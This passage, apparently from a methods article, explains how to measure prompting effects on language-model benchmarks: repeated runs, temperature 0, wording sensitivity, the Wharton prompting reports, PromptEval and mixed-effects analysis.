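Judged this way, some of the null results from 2024 are stronger than the individual comparisons suggest. The average effect of "Let's think step by step" over six models and 750 questions has a 90% interval within about 2 points of zero. The calculation is rough because it ignores the pairing and that all six models answered the same questions. Still, it supports the claim that adding the phrase to a prompt that already allowed reasoning made little difference on average. It does not support the same claim for each model and benchmark, because a gain of 8.67 points in one comparison and a loss of 11.33 in another can cancel in the average.

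## Experiments that repeat runs and reword prompts

Most comparisons so far used one answer per question and one wording per method. Asking each question many times separates luck in the model's answers from luck in the choice of questions. Rewording the prompts shows how much of a method's lead comes from the researcher's choice of words.

### How repeated answers reduce the error

If a prompt answers each of n questions K times, and the researcher averages the K answers to each question, the variance of the prompt's score is, in Miller's notation,

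Var(score) = ( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n

Here x is the prompt's long-run average score on a question, so Var(x) reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty. E[σ²] is the average variance of single answers around these averages. Repeating runs shrinks only the second term, because repeats add no information about questions outside the benchmark.

Miller assumes that the chances of a right answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) 1/12 and E[σ²] 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers then cut the variance of the score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

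Collecting more answers per question also improves comparisons only up to a limit. With 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one to ten answers per question lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. A hundred answers per question would lower it only to about 6.7, and no number of answers would lower it below 6.6. If the benchmark has enough questions, spreading the same 1,980 answers per prompt over 1,980 different questions would lower the minimum detectable effect to about 4.2 points.

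A researcher can estimate how much repeats would help by running each prompt twice and counting the questions on which its result changes. Suppose the results of prompts A and B differ on 8% of GSM8K questions, and each prompt's results differ between its own two runs on 5%. Randomness in the answers then accounts for about 5 of the 8 percentage points. Five answers per question would lower the minimum detectable effect from 2.2 to 1.5 points. If a second run changed the result on only 1% of questions, even unlimited repeats would lower it only to 2.0 points.

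### Why repeats are not new questions

Miller warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent when calculating a standard error. Under the assumptions of the 198-question example, the difference between two prompts has a true standard error of about 2.4 points with 100 answers per question. An unpaired test that treats all 19,800 answers as independent would give about 0.5 points, and two equally good prompts would then appear significantly different about two thirds of the time.

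The correct analysis replaces the McNemar test. It averages each prompt's scores on each question, then calculates the standard error from the 198 per-question differences between those averages.

### Temperature 0

Many researchers set the temperature to 0, so that the model always chooses the most probable next word, and run each question once. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and at temperature 1 its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0 it always gives the more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the randomness in its answers but raises Var(x), the variance across questions in its chance of being right, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single answer at temperature 1 is also 1/4, so the standard error is no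 smaller than before, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

Changing the temperature can also change the score itself. If the chance of a right answer varies evenly across questions from one third to 1, the average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. The prompt that does better at temperature 0 therefore may not do better at the setting people use.

In practice, temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of 198 questions 100 times at temperature 0. With their standard prompt, the model answered 35 of the questions correctly on most runs but incorrectly at least once, and GPT-4o-mini did the same on 21.

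*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 ICLR post, lists hardware among the sources of variation between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server that handles many users' requests together may change that order from one run to the next. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Results can therefore vary between runs even at temperature 0, and a researcher can't measure that variation without repeating the run.

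### The Wharton reports

*Prompting Science Report 1* is the first of four reports in which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested popular prompting advice by running each question many times. All the designs in the table use GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and two also use questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Subject | Prompts | Models | Questions | Runs per question |
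|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting and politeness | 4 | 2 | 198 GPQA | 100 |
| Threats and tips | 9 | 5 | 198 GPQA, 100 MMLU-Pro | 25 |
| Personas | 12 | 6 | 198 GPQA, 300 MMLU-Pro | 25 |

The first report compared four prompts: a standard prompt that specified the answer's format, the same prompt without that instruction, one that began "Please answer the following question", and one that began "I order you to answer the following question". Meincke and colleagues used three standards for passing a question: the model had to answer correctly on all 100 runs, on at least 90, or on at least 51. At each standard, they compared every pair of prompts with a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the two prompts' results.

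Of the 36 comparisons, 12 had uncorrected p-values below 0.05. Holm's correction over all 36 would leave five, and in each of these the standard prompt beat another prompt at the 90- or 100-run threshold. Its lead on passing all 100 runs was 7 to 9 points for GPT-4o and 12 to 15 for GPT-4o-mini. At the 51-run threshold, it had no significant lead over any prompt. The standard prompt therefore seems to have made the answers more consistent without making the models right on more questions. The cause is less clear, because the report gives only the new openings of the polite and commanding prompts, not whether they kept the formatting instruction.

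Politeness had no consistent effect. At the 51-run standard, "Please" scored 6.6 points higher than "I order you" on GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.006) but 4.0 points lower on GPT-4o (p = 0.065). This standard discards information by reducing 100 answers to a pass or a fail. A question that goes from 52 right answers to 98 counts as unchanged, while one that goes from 50 to 51 counts as a gain. The average share of right answers would have been a more sensitive measure.

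*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for step-by-step reasoning, known as chain-of-thought prompting, generally raised the average accuracy of non-reasoning models slightly but also made their answers more variable. Some models then made occasional errors on questions they would otherwise have got right. A method can therefore raise average accuracy while reducing the number of questions a model gets right every time. If a model's accuracy on one question falls from 100% to 96%, the average hardly changes, but the chance of 25 right answers in a row falls to 36%. Models trained to reason gained little or nothing, and Wharton Generative AI Labs reported that they took 20 to 80% longer with the request.

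*I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared a baseline prompt with eight additions, including "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" and the offer of a trillion-dollar tip. It made 40 such comparisons on each benchmark. Five were significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, whereas chance alone would produce about two on each. The report's online summary mentions no correction for multiple comparisons.

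Fourteen of these 15 results came from two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some were losses from a prompt written as a forwarded email, which led the models to discuss the email instead of answering the question. The sentence "This is very important to my career!" changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's GPQA score by 4.0 points, apparently for the better (p = 0.002), but a Bonferroni correction for the 40 comparisons raises that p-value to 0.08.

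*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested personas by telling models to act as experts in eight fields or as one of three low-knowledge characters (a layperson, a young child and a toddler). On GPQA, the only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points (95% interval 2.9 to 16.4, p = 0.005). Correcting for the 18 comparisons between a low-knowledge persona and a baseline raises that p-value to 0.09. All three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's score, and the toddler persona significantly lowered GPT-4o's.

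On MMLU-Pro, Basil and colleagues found that no expert persona significantly helped five of the six models, and they counted nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained from all five expert personas they compared, including 8.9 points from the engineering expert (interval 3.3 to 14.8). They call this a quirk of the model. But in the earlier report, the same model gained almost 10 points on MMLU-Pro from a prompt about a mother's cancer treatment, which also begins by calling the model an expert. Perhaps expert roles do help this model, or the baseline wording may work poorly for it, which would make any alternative look good. Testing several wordings of the baseline would help to tell these explanations apart.

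The intervals in this report are several times wider than they would be if the analysis had counted all 4,950 or 7,500 answers separately, so it evidently did not treat repeats as new questions. But with intervals of six points on either side, the results can't rule out a two-point gain. The evidence for any single model is therefore too weak to support the report's subtitle, "Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy", although the lack of gains across five models makes a large general benefit unlikely.

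As of May 2026, the laboratory had listed no further tests of prompts meant to raise accuracy. Its next study of prompts examined whether instructions hidden in a document can raise the grade a model gives it.

### Large swings on single questions

GPT-4o answered one GPQA question correctly 61 percentage points more often when the prompt used "Please" instead of "I order you", and another 63 points less often. Politeness made little difference to the total score over all 198 questions because the gains and losses almost cancelled out. The ten largest gains from "Please" added 1.6 points to that score, and the ten largest losses subtracted 2.0.

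Even if the wording never mattered, 198 tests at a threshold of 0.05 would produce about ten false positives, so a gain on a single question may be due to chance. Meincke and colleagues tested the 20 largest differences without a correction, but 17 of them would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 198 tests. Most of these 20 differences are therefore probably real, provided that the 100 runs were independent, although picking the largest differences somewhat overstates their size.

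The same kind of result is much weaker evidence with 25 runs. The report on threats and tips describes gains of up to 36 points on single GPQA questions, or nine more right answers out of 25. If 50 of the 198 questions are toss-ups for a model under both prompts, the chance that at least one of them swings by 36 points or more is 54%. The report includes 40 such comparisons between prompts, so luck would produce swings of this size.

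New runs on the selected questions would show which swings are real. To show that politeness helps with a kind of question, such as organic chemistry, a researcher would also need to test new questions of that kind, because a real swing on one question may depend on a detail of its text that no other question shares.

### One wording is a sample of one

"I order you to answer the following question" is only one way to word a commanding prompt, so running it more times doesn't show how other commanding wordings would perform.

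Early experiments suggested that tiny changes to a prompt could greatly affect scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as colons, spacing and capital letters. Across 53 tasks with ten random formats each, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and one LLaMA-2 model had a gap of 76. If a model answered the same 1,000 questions in each format, chance alone would typically produce a gap of only two or three points.

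They found that when one of two LLaMA-2 models led the other by at least 2 points with one format, a different format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were significant in McNemar tests on 1,000 questions. Each test was correct for the format it used. The ranking of two prompting methods could reverse in the same way if someone reworded their prompts.

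Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested about 5,000 paraphrased instructions across 20 models and 39 tasks. For two models in the same family, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the smaller model's average performance by 28% and raised the larger model's by 46%. On 21 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, the wordings differed significantly in a test that compared them all at once.

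However, each wording was scored on only 100 questions, so the largest differences between wordings are partly luck. If 200 paraphrases were equally good, with accuracies near 50% and errors correlated at 0.7, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 15 points. The significance tests are therefore better evidence than the pairs of wordings with the largest differences.

### Estimating scores for a hundred wordings

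Testing 100 wordings on every question costs 100 times as much as testing one. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce this cost with a method called PromptEval. It gives the model a small selection of the possible pairs of wording and question, balanced so that each wording and each question appears about equally often. In its simplest form, it then fits the model

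P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j))

where θ_i measures how good wording i is and β_j how hard question j is. An easy question tells the model little about a wording that got it right, and the formula allows for this. PromptEval uses the fitted values to predict the missing answers, and it combines them with the observed ones to estimate a score for each wording. More elaborate versions also use features of the text, so that similar wordings can share information.

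The result is a distribution of scores. The median is the score of a typical wording, the 5th percentile is that of an unlucky one, and the 95th is what a skilled prompt writer might achieve. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated such percentiles for 100 wordings using only as many answers as it takes to test two. Within a subject, about 200 of a possible 25,000 answers were enough to estimate the median, but the extreme percentiles needed more.

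The formula assumes that a better wording helps on every question, but the Wharton experiments found wordings that helped on some questions and hurt on others. PromptEval is therefore better for estimating total scores than for predicting single answers. It also has to be given a list of wordings, and Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose one.

In one experiment, 15 open models were tested on MMLU with 100 prompt wordings. The wording made little difference to a model's average over all subjects, but within a single subject the best and worst wordings typically differed by about 10 points. Much of this contrast may come from sample size. If all 100 wordings were equally good, with 65% accuracy and errors correlated at 0.7 between wordings, chance would produce a gap between the best and worst of about 8 points on a subject of average size (246 questions) and about 1 point on the whole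 benchmark.

### When structured prompts change a ranking

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested whether better prompts would change the order of models on a leaderboard. On six models and seven benchmarks, they compared HELM's standard prompts with four alternatives built in DSPy, a framework for writing and optimising prompts. When each model used its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

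Some of these changes could be due to chance. On 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% with the best prompts. Neither lead is significant in an unpaired test. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead, and the 6.5-point lead is far larger than chance would produce.

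The evidence about methods is stronger. Chain-of-thought raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, while the optimisers, which also used chain-of-thought, reached only 66.3%. Aali and colleagues pooled all the answers and applied McNemar tests with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Chain-of-thought and both optimisers significantly beat the standard prompt. Pooling treats six models' answers to the same question as independent, which overstates the precision, but an average gain of about five points over 5,351 questions would still be significant after correcting for this.

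The study also tested wording by accident, because two of its five prompts gave the same zero-shot instruction, one in HELM's template and the other in DSPy's. Their averages differed by less than a point, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 40.4% on GPQA with HELM's template and 55.8% with DSPy's. On GSM8K, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 84.0% with HELM's and 77.3% with DSPy's. A researcher's conclusions about zero-shot prompting could therefore differ considerably depending on the template used. Each score comes from a single run at temperature 0, a setting Aali and colleagues call deterministic, but run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

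### Is it the model or the grader?

Some of this sensitivity may come from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt wordings. They first used conventional scoring, which for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. They then let the models write their answers and asked another language model whether each answer matched the official one.

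On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt wordings under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average correlation between the four open models' rankings under different wordings also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On MATH, where the conventional scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either scoring method.

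This is a serious objection to the older experiments. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of the options, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on most of their tasks. But the new scoring also required the models to write an answer instead of having their probabilities read off, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the grading itself. And if a user's software reads answers as rigidly as the older scoring did, an answer in the wrong form is still a failure for that user.

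Some sensitivity to wording remained. On GPQA, the correlation between the four models' rankings rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human graders checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 27% of all these questions, and 48% of those from GPQA, the answer was right with some wordings and wrong with others. Most of these changes cancel out in the total, so accuracy can stay stable even when individual answers change.

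Even the stable totals vary enough to affect claims about small differences. With the language model as judge, most models' scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.1 points between wordings. If that standard deviation is 1 point for each of two methods, and each method is tested with one wording, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 points from wording alone, which is about as large as A's 1.5-point lead over B.

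### Testing a method instead of a phrase

To compare two methods, a researcher can write several wordings of each, run them all on the same questions and fit a mixed-effects model. Such a model distinguishes fixed effects, which are the specific differences the researcher wants to estimate, from random effects, which come from things that merely happened to be in the sample. In the notation of the statistical language R, a suitable model is

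correct ~ method + (1 + method | question) + (1 | wording)

The first term is the difference between the methods. The second allows questions to vary in difficulty and in how much a method helps on them. The third allows each wording to be better or worse than its method's average. For right-or-wrong answers, the model should be logistic, so that it predicts the probability of a right answer. If there are several runs, another term for each combination of wording and question keeps the repeats from counting as independent evidence.

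The effect on the standard error is easy to approximate. If W is the number of wordings per method, τ the standard deviation of their true accuracies and d the share of discordant questions, then

SE ≈ √( 2τ²/W + d/n )

More questions shrink only the second term. The table assumes that τ is 1 point and d is 8%.

| Wordings of each method | Standard error, 1,319 questions | Standard error, 14,042 questions |
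|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |

With one wording per method, a lead of 1.5 points on GSM8K is smaller than its standard error, and using all of MMLU instead hardly reduces that error. The researcher also can't estimate τ from one wording per method, and so can't detect the problem from the data. Using five wordings of each method reduces the standard error more than a tenfold increase in questions does. The table slightly understates this benefit, because averaging over wordings also reduces the randomness in the answers. However, with only five wordings per method, the threshold for significance should be about 2.3 standard errors instead of 1.96, because the estimate of τ is uncertain.

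*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulates grades for 120 short texts, using four prompts, three models and five runs. Repeated runs of the same prompt and model agreed almost perfectly (0.93, where 1 is perfect), but the reliability of a single grade fell to 0.74 when other prompts and models counted as equally acceptable. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four calls split between two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the sizes of these effects, so they are not evidence about real models. The simulation still shows that four wordings give a poor estimate of the variance between wordings. The 95% interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996, and Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings instead.

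The factors a researcher treats as random determine what a mixed-effects model tests. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025), a study of recommendation systems, treats users and models as random but gives each prompt its own fixed effect. Its analysis can therefore identify wordings that work for many users and models, but it can't show that a method still works when its prompt is reworded. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a basic prompt, chain-of-thought and a third strategy as a sample of common approaches. This estimates how much the choice of approach matters in general, but doesn't test whether chain-of-thought is better than the basic prompt.

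Researchers do not draw wordings at random from a defined population, so the objection about benchmark questions applies here too. They can at least decide in advance what counts as a wording of the method. Kishore advises having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent, and warns that near-identical paraphrases understate variation and paraphrases that change the task overstate it. A company that will use one exact prompt needs only an ordinary paired test of that prompt, because its wording is fixed.

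Aali and colleagues compared three prompts without chain-of-thought and three matching prompts with it on MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations. GPT-4o averaged 19.9% without chain-of-thought and 26.8% with it, with standard deviations between variants of 1.0 and 0.2 points. A small Qwen model averaged 8.7% and 21.7%, with standard deviations of 3.5 and 1.0 points. A t-test that treats each variant as one observation gives a p-value below 0.05 for both models. Three variants per condition is a small sample, and some of them came from an optimiser, but the gain from chain-of-thought on this benchmark clearly does not depend on a single phrase.
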